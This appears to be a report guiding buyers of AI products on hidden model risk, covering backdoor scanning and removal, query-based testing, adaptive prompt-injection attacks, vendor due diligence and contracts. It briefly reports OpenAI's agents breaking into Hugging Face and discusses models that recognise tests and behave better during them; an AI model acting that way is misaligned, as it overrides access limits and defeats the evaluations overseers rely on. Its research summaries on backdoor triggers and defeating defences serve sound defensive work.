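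The backdoor rate of one in 1,000 and the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent are both assumptions. Nobody knows how many published models have backdoors. Microsoft's test had no false alarms, but it included only 13 clean models, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that flags 5 per cent of clean models would flag none of the 13 about half the time, since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51. One that flags 20.6 per cent would flag none about 5 per cent of the time, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the test is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent.

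| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 99,900 clean models | Share of flagged models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 21% | about 21,000 | 0.4% |

Microsoft would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent.

An alarm means more to a buyer who already has grounds for suspicion. If the buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 per cent before the scan, an alarm raises it to about 66 per cent, again assuming a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

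Microsoft's scanner also reports the phrase that changed the model's behaviour, which the buyer can try in a few minutes. If the phrase makes the model answer every question with an insult, the buyer has far better evidence than the alarm alone. One of the 13 clean models came close to a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. A person who read those answers would probably have been less concerned. Weight analysis that gives only a score provides no phrase to try. Even a phrase that reliably causes harm may be a natural trojan that nobody planted.

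At the same rates, if the scanner raises no alarm, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 7,800. This applies only if the backdoor is like the ones in Microsoft's test. A clean scan is no evidence against a type of backdoor that the scanner cannot detect.

### Removing a backdoor

If a buyer finds a trigger and blocks it with an input filter, other words may still activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words other than those used in training also produced harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases that refer to Joe Biden and found that it also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

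Another option is to undo the suspicious changes in the weights. Khilar's method can point to a trigger word, but the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time after all the weights the method had examined were restored to their original values. The weights that reveal a trigger are not necessarily the ones that produce the planted behaviour.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that switched from English to French or German. The researchers used a second network to separate the models' internal activity into patterns. Some patterns identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while turning off certain others suppressed it. The researchers found these patterns by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so a buyer would need to know the trigger to use this method.

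Pruning, which deletes parts of a model, can weaken a backdoor if the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's general abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tried this on backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests. Deleting half of the attention heads, the components that calculate attention, cut the backdoors' average success rate from about 21 to 10 per cent, but also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter. Pruning did not help against backdoors that make answers negative in tone. After the researchers deleted 90 per cent of the parts, these backdoors worked more often than before, even though the models did no better than guessing on general knowledge.

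Further training is unreliable too, as *Sleeper Agents* showed. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which defenders can then use against the backdoor. This may help the search, but the buyer would still have to check that the model had named every trigger.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. The methods they studied can reduce the threat, but the defender cannot be certain the model is clean afterwards. A buyer who confirms a backdoor should therefore replace the model if possible. If the backdoor came from fine-tuning, the buyer can have the original base model fine-tuned again on clean data. If it was already in the base model, the buyer needs a different base model.

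## What a buyer's own tests can show

Most scanners for planted behaviour need the model's weights, which customers of a hosted model never receive. They can still send the model inputs and check its answers. Such tests can measure quite precisely how often a model fails in ordinary use, but they reveal much less about what it will do when someone attacks it.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the buyer can work with | Questions it helps to answer |
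|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The answers to its own inputs | How often does the model fail on our ordinary work? Do attacks we know about succeed? |
| Queries with scores | The answers and the probabilities behind them | How likely is a harmful answer that has not appeared yet? |
| Weights | The model's internal calculations, and the ability to train it further | Does a scanner find signs of a backdoor? Do unwanted abilities return after fine-tuning? |
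| Weights with training records | All of the above, plus the data, the training code and the vendor's own test results | Did private or suspicious data go into the model? What did the vendor leave untested? |

Scores help a buyer detect rare failures. Suppose the model in the hospital app has partly memorised a patient's ten-digit phone number and gives each correct digit a probability of 50 per cent. It will produce the whole number about once in 1,000 attempts. A buyer who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the number once. If the vendor also supplies the probability of each digit, the buyer can multiply the ten probabilities and find the chance of the whole number appearing almost immediately. The buyer must already know the number to do this, but a hospital does know its patients' numbers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models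 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) likewise recommends scores so that evaluators can estimate a model's tendencies directly instead of relying on sampling.

Few companies have enough access to answer the questions much further down the table. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company deploying another developer's model typically holds the logs, prompts and configuration, but not the weights or training data. A vendor can also provide training records without the weights, which would let the buyer answer some of the questions in the last row.

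### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. A model accepts so many inputs that the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the guesses tend to miss backdoors and other unusual failures. The auditor also cannot test the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses to reveal an address, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that the vendor could later remove. No finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions.

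*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum an audit needs. Query results show how the system behaves in practice, whatever is inside, and an auditor can use the same method on any kind of model. This is an advantage for a buyer, because the customers will use the whole product, filters included. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an interest in keeping auditors out.

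Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditors' size, how many queries each could make and how much of the audited model each could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Both tasks used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for large models, but it makes sense that queries work well for measuring an honest vendor's product and badly for exposing a dishonest vendor.

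Queries alone can reveal planted flaws in a model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk score that was too low for a certain group. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using only its predictions, and a typical audit took 16 minutes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also audited two models with access to their weights, but its descriptions of them were hardly more accurate.

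It also raised many doubtful alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check, mostly because they were real but small, and 15 per cent did not exist in the model. The planted flaws were also broad. Each underestimated group, for example, contained 6 to 13 per cent of patients, so an auditor who tried a few thousand varied patients would test many from these groups. But someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no ordinary patient would have.

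A buyer should not expect a vendor to offer deep access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days to investigate at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital tests the summarising app on n transcripts drawn at random from its own records, and the app never leaves out an allergy. If the app's true failure rate is p, it gets any one transcript right with probability 1 − p, and all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline rate is the one for which

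(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After n independent tests without a failure, then, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

If an app passes all 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. An app that failed at that rate would have a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of passing every test. The confidence level describes the testing method. A hospital that always tested this way would wrongly clear an app with a higher failure rate at most one time in 20. If the app fails one of the 3,000 tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/3,000, or 1.6 failures in 1,000.

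Even if 3,000 tests find no failures, that may not be good enough. A hospital with 200,000 appointments a year could still get up to 200 summaries that omit the patient's allergies. Lowering that limit from one in 1,000 to one in a million would take 3 million tests, and somebody has to check every summary. At two minutes each, checking 3,000 summaries already takes 100 hours.

The tests must also be independent. If the hospital writes 30 transcripts and makes 100 slightly reworded copies of each, the app may treat all the copies of a transcript alike. In that case, the hospital has run closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the limit is about 10 per cent.

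### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Transcripts from adult clinics provide little evidence of how the product will perform in a children's ward, where doctors and parents talk differently. The hospital can fix this by adding children's appointments to the sample, but no sample of ordinary work can represent the inputs an attacker would choose.

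Suppose a company tests the spam filter with the planted trigger word "quillwort" on 10,000 ordinary spam emails and it catches all of them. The rule of three then puts the failure rate below 0.03 per cent. If "quillwort" occurs in one ordinary spam email in 10 million, the backdoor adds only about one failure in 10 million, and the limit is correct. But if a criminal who knows the trigger puts it in every message, nearly all of them get through. The limit doesn't apply to these messages because the company tested the filter on its usual spam, which almost never contains the trigger.

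The same reasoning applies to evasion and prompt injection, although nobody planted those weaknesses. The rule of three supports a conclusion from a finite number of queries only if future inputs resemble the tested ones, so it does not contradict Casper and colleagues. Attackers have good reason to choose inputs that differ from those the buyer tested.

### Attackers who adapt

A vendor may test its product against attacks and report, for instance, that it blocked 99 per cent of them. Such figures usually come from a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and change it.

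Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. They used a large amount of computing power and also held a contest with over 500 participants, so the results show what determined attackers can do, not how often an ordinary criminal will succeed.

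Later work that tested some of the same defences found the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against defences that did well on a fixed test, though those attacks were run only on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. A good score can also come from the model rather than the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), only 0.3 per cent of the fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any security product tested on that model would have looked excellent even if it did nothing. A buyer should also ask the vendor for the result without the defence.

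An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 150 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. This is the same arithmetic as the rule of three, since 3/150 is 2 per cent. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts.

Adaptive tests can also mislead if the tester is not good at them. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, reports trying an automated tool that adapts its attacks. The tool made no progress against most of the systems tested, and the paper declines to count this as evidence that its training method is robust. A buyer can guard against mistaking a poor attack for a secure product by first trying the attack on a system known to be weak. If the attack fails there as well, the problem lies with the attack.

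### The Epic Sepsis Model

Vendors' figures can also be wrong for a buyer when nobody attacks the product. Epic Systems sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals. The software included a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

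The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent), although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

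The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic based its figures on sepsis cases identified from billing codes and dated from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by detecting cases that staff have already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one in official statistics and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients. Somebody had to compare the model's scores with what happened to patients to expose the difference, because reading its weights would not have done so.

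The Michigan result did not hold everywhere either. In outside tests, this version's AUC ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had started work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). It released this second version in 2022 and adopted an international definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

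| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in 2021 |
| Second | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems |

This time the vendor's figures held up, but they were not enough for a hospital to decide how to use the model. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged at those settings did not have sepsis. Each health system had also trained the model further on its own patients, so no two were using quite the same model. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

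### Searching for planted code through queries

A buyer who knows what harm to look for can sometimes find planted behaviour by querying the model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models that complete programs. The tester first names a type of vulnerability, such as code that connects to a website without checking that the site is genuine.

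The scan relies on the tendency of poisoned models to write the rest of the planted code once its first token appears, even without the trigger. The tester takes 20 harmless unfinished programs, adds the same token to each and lets the model continue. If many of the continuations have the same structure, ignoring details such as variable names, another language model checks that structure for the vulnerability. The scan repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that takes 640,000 requests for each type of vulnerability, which a vendor's usage limits might well prevent.

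The scan was more than 97 per cent accurate on 117 models, most of which Yan and colleagues had poisoned themselves, using four known attacks and three types of vulnerability. Only 27 of the models were clean, so by the rule of three, even a perfect record on them would have shown only that the false-alarm rate was below about 11 per cent. A clean result applies only to the vulnerabilities the tester named. A model with a different planted vulnerability would pass, and so might one with a backdoor that queries provably cannot detect.

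### When the vendor changes the model

The vendor of a hosted model can replace it without notice, and the buyer's earlier test results then no longer apply. If a hospital runs 3,000 tests in May, the vendor replaces the model in June, and the hospital then runs 1,000 more, only those 1,000 apply to the new model. The same goes for a new filter or standing instruction, which can alter the answers as much as new weights can.

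A buyer can detect large changes in a model by running the same saved inputs every week. Suppose the model answers 95 per cent of 1,000 saved questions correctly. If its accuracy drops to 90 per cent, it will make about 50 more errors, whereas chance typically changes the count by only about 10 between two runs. A drop to 94 per cent adds only about 10 errors, which the buyer could easily mistake for chance variation. Comparing the model's probability scores can reveal smaller changes, because a new model will seldom give exactly the same scores as the old one, though rounding on different hardware can also shift them slightly.

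Rerunning saved inputs would not reveal a new backdoor, because those inputs would not contain its trigger. The buyer should use a fixed, dated version of the model if the vendor offers one, log the version and date with every answer, and repeat the full tests before moving to a new version.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can mislead if the model behaves differently during it. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The vendor of a hosted model could also recognise a tester's account and treat its requests with special care. Language models may react to a test even if nobody intends it. Goyal and colleagues mention models that are becoming "eval-aware", which means they pick up signs that someone is evaluating them. A transcript about a patient called John Smith, with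 an invented address and an unusually tidy list of allergies, contains several such signs.

If a product behaves well only when it detects a test, a buyer's tests can't show how often it will fail in normal use. By the rule of three, a run of n independent tests with no failures gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but here that limit applies only to the failure rate during tests. Running more tests lowers the limit without showing anything more about normal use.

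The hospital can avoid this problem by checking real work afterwards. Each month, doctors could pick 300 summaries at random and compare them with the transcripts. The app cannot predict which appointments they will choose. Suppose it passed all 3,000 tests, but the doctors find three summaries among the 300 that omit an allergy. If the failure rate in use were one in 1,000 or lower, they would find that many less than 1 per cent of the time. The app may have recognised the tests, but the vendor may also have changed it, or the test transcripts may have been easier than real ones. In each case, the hospital should give the 300 checked summaries more weight than the 3,000 tests.

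### A test plan for each kind of access

A buyer that can only query the product should define failure before testing starts, then draw test inputs at random from its own records and keep them secret from the vendor. It can use an ordinary customer account so that the vendor does not recognise the tester. If 3,000 tests cost too much, 300 without a failure still indicate a failure rate below 1 per cent. Important groups, such as children, need enough tests of their own. With the vendor's permission, people who know the product should then attack it for several days, changing their approach whenever an attempt fails. They can also vary details that might be triggers, such as the date or the buyer's name, although they would miss most triggers. After the purchase, the buyer should run the saved inputs every week and check the product's real work every month.

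If the vendor supplies scores as well as answers, the buyer can calculate the probability of specific answers that must never appear. A hospital that pays for fine-tuning could add a few invented patients to the training data and check afterwards whether the model gives their phone numbers an unusually high probability. If it does, the model has probably memorised real patients' details too. The buyer should also save the scores for its weekly inputs.

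A buyer with the weights should run all of these tests on the exact file it will install and record the file's hash. It can also scan for backdoors and have specialists use the weights to calculate crafted inputs, a faster way to find weaknesses than trial and error. A buyer that plans to fine-tune the model or round its weights has to test again afterwards, because abilities that the developer suppressed can return after a little further training. The buyer should also test the finished product, because the product's filters and tools will change what an attacker can do.

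Training records help the buyer decide what to test. A program can search them for the buyer's own confidential documents, data of unknown origin and websites that attackers are known to have controlled. Gaps in the vendor's test reports are just as useful. If the reports cover only adult patients, for example, a hospital should start its own tests with the children's ward.

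## Due diligence before and after the purchase

After testing a product, a buyer still has to decide whether to buy it, on what terms and for which tasks. Due diligence on hidden model risk means listing what could go wrong and finding a response to each risk. The buyer can look for evidence that the risk is small, agree a contract term that requires the vendor to deal with it, or limit how staff use the product so that a failure does little damage. If a serious risk has no workable response, the buyer should not buy the product.

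Suppose an insurer is considering an assistant for home insurance claims. Customers send in 480 claims every working day, with letters, photographs and builders' invoices, and a claims handler takes about 30 minutes to compare each one with the customer's policy. The assistant is a hosted language model that reads the documents and the customer's record and writes a summary, which cuts the handler's time to 20 minutes. Over 250 working days this saves 20,000 hours, worth £600,000 at £30 an hour. The vendor charges £200,000 a year. It wants access to the records of all 900,000 customers, and it offers to let the assistant pay claims under £500 and reject claims that the policy does not cover, without involving a handler.

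The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American healthcare organisations, sets out a procedure for such purchases in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). It advises buyers to ask first whether they need AI at all. Conventional software could process an online form with fixed fields, for example, but the insurer would still get invoices in hundreds of layouts. The buyer then rates the product as low, medium, high or critical by the harm a failure could cause. Fraud detection that automatically rejects claims is rated high, while a product whose output people review before they decide is rated medium. The insurer can therefore lower the rating by leaving decisions to its claims handlers, even if it learns nothing new about the model.

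Its list of risks might begin like this:

| Risk | Evidence to look for | Contract term | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries leave out something important | The insurer's own tests on past claims | Notice before the model changes | Handlers keep the original documents open |
| A claimant hides instructions in a document | Attacks by testers who adapt to failures | Permission to attack the product | No access to other customers' records |
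| Someone planted a backdoor | The origin of the base model and the data | Duty to report suspected tampering | No power to pay or reject claims |
| The vendor trains on customers' records | An audit of how the vendor handles data | Ban on training without written consent | The insurer removes details the model does not need |
| Intruders break into the vendor or its host | A report on the security of both companies | Fast reporting of incidents | The vendor stores documents only briefly |
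| The vendor withdraws the product | The vendor's accounts | Long notice and return of data | Handlers can still work without it |

The evidence is weakest for backdoors because no document or test can rule one out, so the insurer depends almost entirely on the last column for that risk.

### What each kind of evidence proves

Most vendor assessments start with a questionnaire. The answers are only the vendor's claims, and the employee who filled in the form may never have met the people who trained the model. The wording of the questions matters a lot. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, updated in March 2026, gives a key question for each of ten risks, such as how the vendor makes sure that nobody has tampered with its training data. A vendor cannot answer that with just a yes. A vendor that trained its model on trillions of words from the web also cannot truthfully promise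 that nobody tampered with them, so a good answer describes what the vendor checked, what it found and which data it could not trace. "We follow industry best practice" is a bad answer because it gives none of this information.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a standard questionnaire for AI vendors based on its catalogue of security controls. A vendor can complete it once and post the answers in the association's public register, which saves work for both the vendor and its customers. However, the answers are the vendor's own claims unless someone independent checks them.

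Model documentation gives the developer's own account of what the model is for, how it was trained and how well it did in tests. The list of limitations is often the most believable part, because a developer has little reason to invent weaknesses. If the claims assistant's documentation lists tests on typed letters only, the insurer knows to try handwritten ones. Accurate documentation can still mislead a buyer whose situation is different, as hospitals found with Epic's figures for its sepsis model.

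Outside certifiers usually assess the company rather than the model. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, means that a certifier found the required policies, responsibilities and risk reviews in place. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm tests whether a vendor's security controls worked over a period of months. Both documents could be accurate even if the vendor's model contains a backdoor. They are more useful against break-ins, provided the buyer reads the scope, because a report on the vendor's offices may not cover the company that runs the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that buyers who rely solely on standard questionnaires and certificates may take on vendors whose products later prove biased, insecure or unreliable.

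An outside audit can examine the model itself, but its value depends on which version the auditors saw, what access they had, who chose the questions and whether the vendor could edit the report. A buyer should ask for the whole report, not just the summary, and speak to the auditors if possible. It should also call some of the vendor's customers, who can say how often the product changed without warning and how long the vendor took to admit a mistake.

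### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a conventional program, so a company can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. An AI bill of materials also covers the models, datasets and outside services in a product. The Australian guidance tells organisations to require both from their vendors.

Until recently, buyers had little official advice on what to expect in such a list. On 12 May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group published a set of minimum elements in seven groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released it with its partners in the other G7 countries and the EU. The guidance is voluntary, but following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA,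 G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the document to change as AI develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

Several of the same governments also updated their advice on ordinary software bills of materials in 2026, replacing an American document from 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) covers all software, including AI, and tells organisations that buy software to request a bill of materials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) adds that AI systems may need extra elements. A buyer should therefore ask for both the ordinary and the AI-specific information, whether in one document or two.

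Suppose the claims assistant's list names an open-weight base model with its version and hash, 40,000 claims from three other insurers used for fine-tuning, a program that turns scanned letters into text, a library that connects the application to the model, and the company that runs the model. The insurer can download the base model and scan it for backdoors, even though the finished product is hosted. It can ask whether the other insurers agreed to the use of their claims and whether the assistant ever repeats names from them. If attackers publish a malicious release of the library, as they did with LiteLLM, the insurer can search the lists for all its products in a few minutes instead of writing to every vendor. It may also discover that its fraud detection product uses the same base model and could fail on the same documents.

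The vendor writes the component list, so its accuracy depends on the vendor's knowledge and honesty. Many vendors have never traced their base model's origins. An entry marked "unknown" is more useful than a missing one because the buyer can ask about it. Even a complete list does not show how the components behave. It also goes out of date with the next release, so the contract should require a new list whenever a component changes.

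### Whether questionnaires reward paperwork

A common objection to these assessments is that they reward skill at filling in forms more than good security. The sample questions in the health council's guide fill about 15 pages. A large vendor can employ people to answer them, while a small one with a safer product may give up. Some people who promote such assessments also have a commercial interest in them. One of the guide's two leaders, for example, works for Censinet, which sells software for assessing vendors.

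A buyer learns little from a question if careful and careless vendors usually give the same answer. Suppose half the vendors on the market are careful, and 90 per cent of the careful vendors and 80 per cent of the careless ones say they protect their training data. Hearing a vendor say so raises the chance that it is careful from 50 to only 53 per cent.

A request is worth making if a careless vendor would struggle to meet it. For example, the buyer could pick one dataset from the vendor's list and ask for its source, its collection date and the results of any checks by the end of the next day. To use invented figures, if half of vendors are careful, and 70 per cent of careful vendors and 10 per cent of careless ones can meet this request, a vendor that meets it has an 88 per cent chance of being careful, and one that fails has a 25 per cent chance. The buyer could also ask the vendor to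 restore last month's version while the buyer watches, or to show who last changed the weights.

Written answers still have some value, because a false one gives the buyer a legal claim if the contract makes the answers binding, and a vague one may show that nobody at the vendor knows the answer. But a buyer will probably learn more by asking ten questions and requesting proof for each answer than by sending a 15-page checklist.

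### How bank supervisors treat vendor models

Banks buy models to score borrowers, detect fraud and price investments, and bank supervisors had to deal with vendors' secrecy long before language models. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published joint guidance on model risk, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Under this guidance (OCC, 2011), a bank should require the vendor to explain the model's design and intended use, supply test results and state where the model may be unreliable. The bank should then validate its own use of the model, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

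The guidance suggested two methods for testing a vendor's model. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes one input, keeps the others fixed, and watches the result. If raising an applicant's income from $30,000 to $31,000 increases the estimated chance of default from 4 to 9 per cent, the bank should ask why. In benchmarking, the bank runs the same applicants through a second model and investigates the differences. Under the guidance, banks should also compare the vendor's predictions with what happened to their own customers, and plan for the vendor going out of business.

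In April 2026 the two supervisors and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced that guidance with the text in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still describes understanding a vendor's model, validating it and monitoring its results as sound practice, but acknowledges that the bank may not get the code, data or methodology. Its section on vendors no longer mentions a plan for when the model is no longer available. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

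The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore would not apply directly to the insurer's claims assistant if a bank bought it. The supervisors planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

In November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The main principle is that controls should depend on what could happen if the AI fails, however simple the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026). For vendor products, examiners may look at whether the bank can see what the vendor's agents do, whether it hears about changes and incidents, and who is responsible for harm to customers,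 according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a model once may not be enough if a third party can change it afterwards.

The framework creates no new requirements either. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that most of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Supervisors may be stricter than these texts suggest. Unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) said that in October US regulators were asking banks how they limit and monitor AI agents and how they would shut them down. The agencies declined to comment. General vendor rules may also change, since the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include September's proposed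 guidance on third-party risk.

None of these documents applies to the insurer, but the insurer can borrow from all of them. The 2011 text is still the most useful on what to request from a vendor, even though the supervisors have withdrawn it. The withdrawal may weaken banks' bargaining position, because banks can no longer tell a vendor who resists handing over test results that a supervisor expects them to get those results.

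### Contract terms

Evidence describes the product on the day of the purchase, and the contract has to deal with what happens later. The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers standard software contracts insufficient for AI and suggests some specific periods:

| Event | Suggested period |
|---|---|
| Routine update | 30 days' notice |
| Security patch | 72 hours' notice |
| Security incident | Report within 24 to 48 hours |
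| End of the contract | Return of the buyer's data within 30 days |
| Withdrawal of the product | At least 12 to 18 months' notice |

The contract should define a change broadly enough to include new weights, a different base model, a rewritten standing instruction, a new filter and a new host. The notice must leave time for testing. If the insurer retests the assistant on 300 past claims and a handler needs 10 minutes to check each summary, the work takes 50 hours. That fits into 30 days, but for a security patch the insurer might check 40 claims on the first day and the rest later. The 2011 bank guidance recommended running the old and new versions of a model side by side and comparing both with what actually happened. To allow this, the vendor must keep the old version available for a while.

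The council also suggests a right to delay or reject updates. A vendor that serves all its customers from one copy of a hosted model will probably refuse, and a buyer that delays a security patch stays exposed to the flaw it fixes. A fixed period of, say, 60 days when both the old and new versions are available is easier to get and gives most of the benefit.

A buyer that tests a hosted product by attacking it without permission may breach the vendor's terms of use. The contract should allow such tests on the version that customers use, and let the buyer hire specialists to run them. Vendors usually want the results kept confidential, which is reasonable as long as the buyer can still report dangerous behaviour to a regulator. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends audit rights, which let the buyer check, for example, how the vendor stores data.

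The definition of an incident should also cover privacy breaches that involve no break-in. If an assistant puts one customer's address in another customer's summary, a clause that covers only "unauthorised access to systems" might not apply. The vendor should have to keep the inputs, outputs and version numbers long enough for an investigation, and help the buyer carry it out.

Many incidents will start at a subcontractor, as Notion's did at Fireworks. If the host has 48 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor then has 48 hours to tell the insurer, the insurer may not hear for four days. The contract can instead count the vendor's 48 hours from when the host finds out, which forces the vendor to agree a shorter deadline with its host. The contract should also name all subcontractors that handle the buyer's data, bind them to the same security and privacy terms, and give the buyer a say before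 the vendor adds another.

When the contract ends, the vendor should return the buyer's data in a format that other products can read and delete its own copies. If the vendor fine-tuned a model on that data, the contract should also cover the resulting weights, because they may have memorised some of it. The simplest solution is to ban training on the buyer's data from the start, unless the buyer agrees in writing.

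Most of these terms help only after something has gone wrong, and the compensation may be small. If the vendor limits its liability to one year's fees, the insurer can recover at most £200,000. If all the insurer's records leaked, writing to its 900,000 customers at £1 a letter would alone cost £900,000. The insurer would do better to prevent the assistant from accessing most of those records.

### Buyers with little leverage

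A small company cannot negotiate most of these terms. Even the health council, whose cybersecurity group has more than 480 members, lists one-sided contracts among its sector's main problems. It also lists vendors who refuse to sign the privacy agreement that American hospitals need.

Small banks have a similar difficulty with the few companies that supply their main software. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* reports that the OCC asked small banks about their experience with these vendors. Banking associations have proposed ways to share the work. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) calls on regulators to support standards and certification, and considers using the Bank Service Company Act, which lets supervisors examine some of the banks' suppliers. A certificate that thousands of buyers rely on could justify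 a much more thorough check than any one buyer could pay for, but the certificate would have to cover the model as well as the vendor's policies.

A small buyer can also take many precautions without the vendor's agreement. An insurance broker with eight employees can compare vendors' published terms and reject vendors that train on customers' data. It can pay monthly instead of signing a three-year contract, remove names from documents before submitting them, and keep customer records where the assistant cannot access them. The health council advises small organisations to start with a short set of essential questions.

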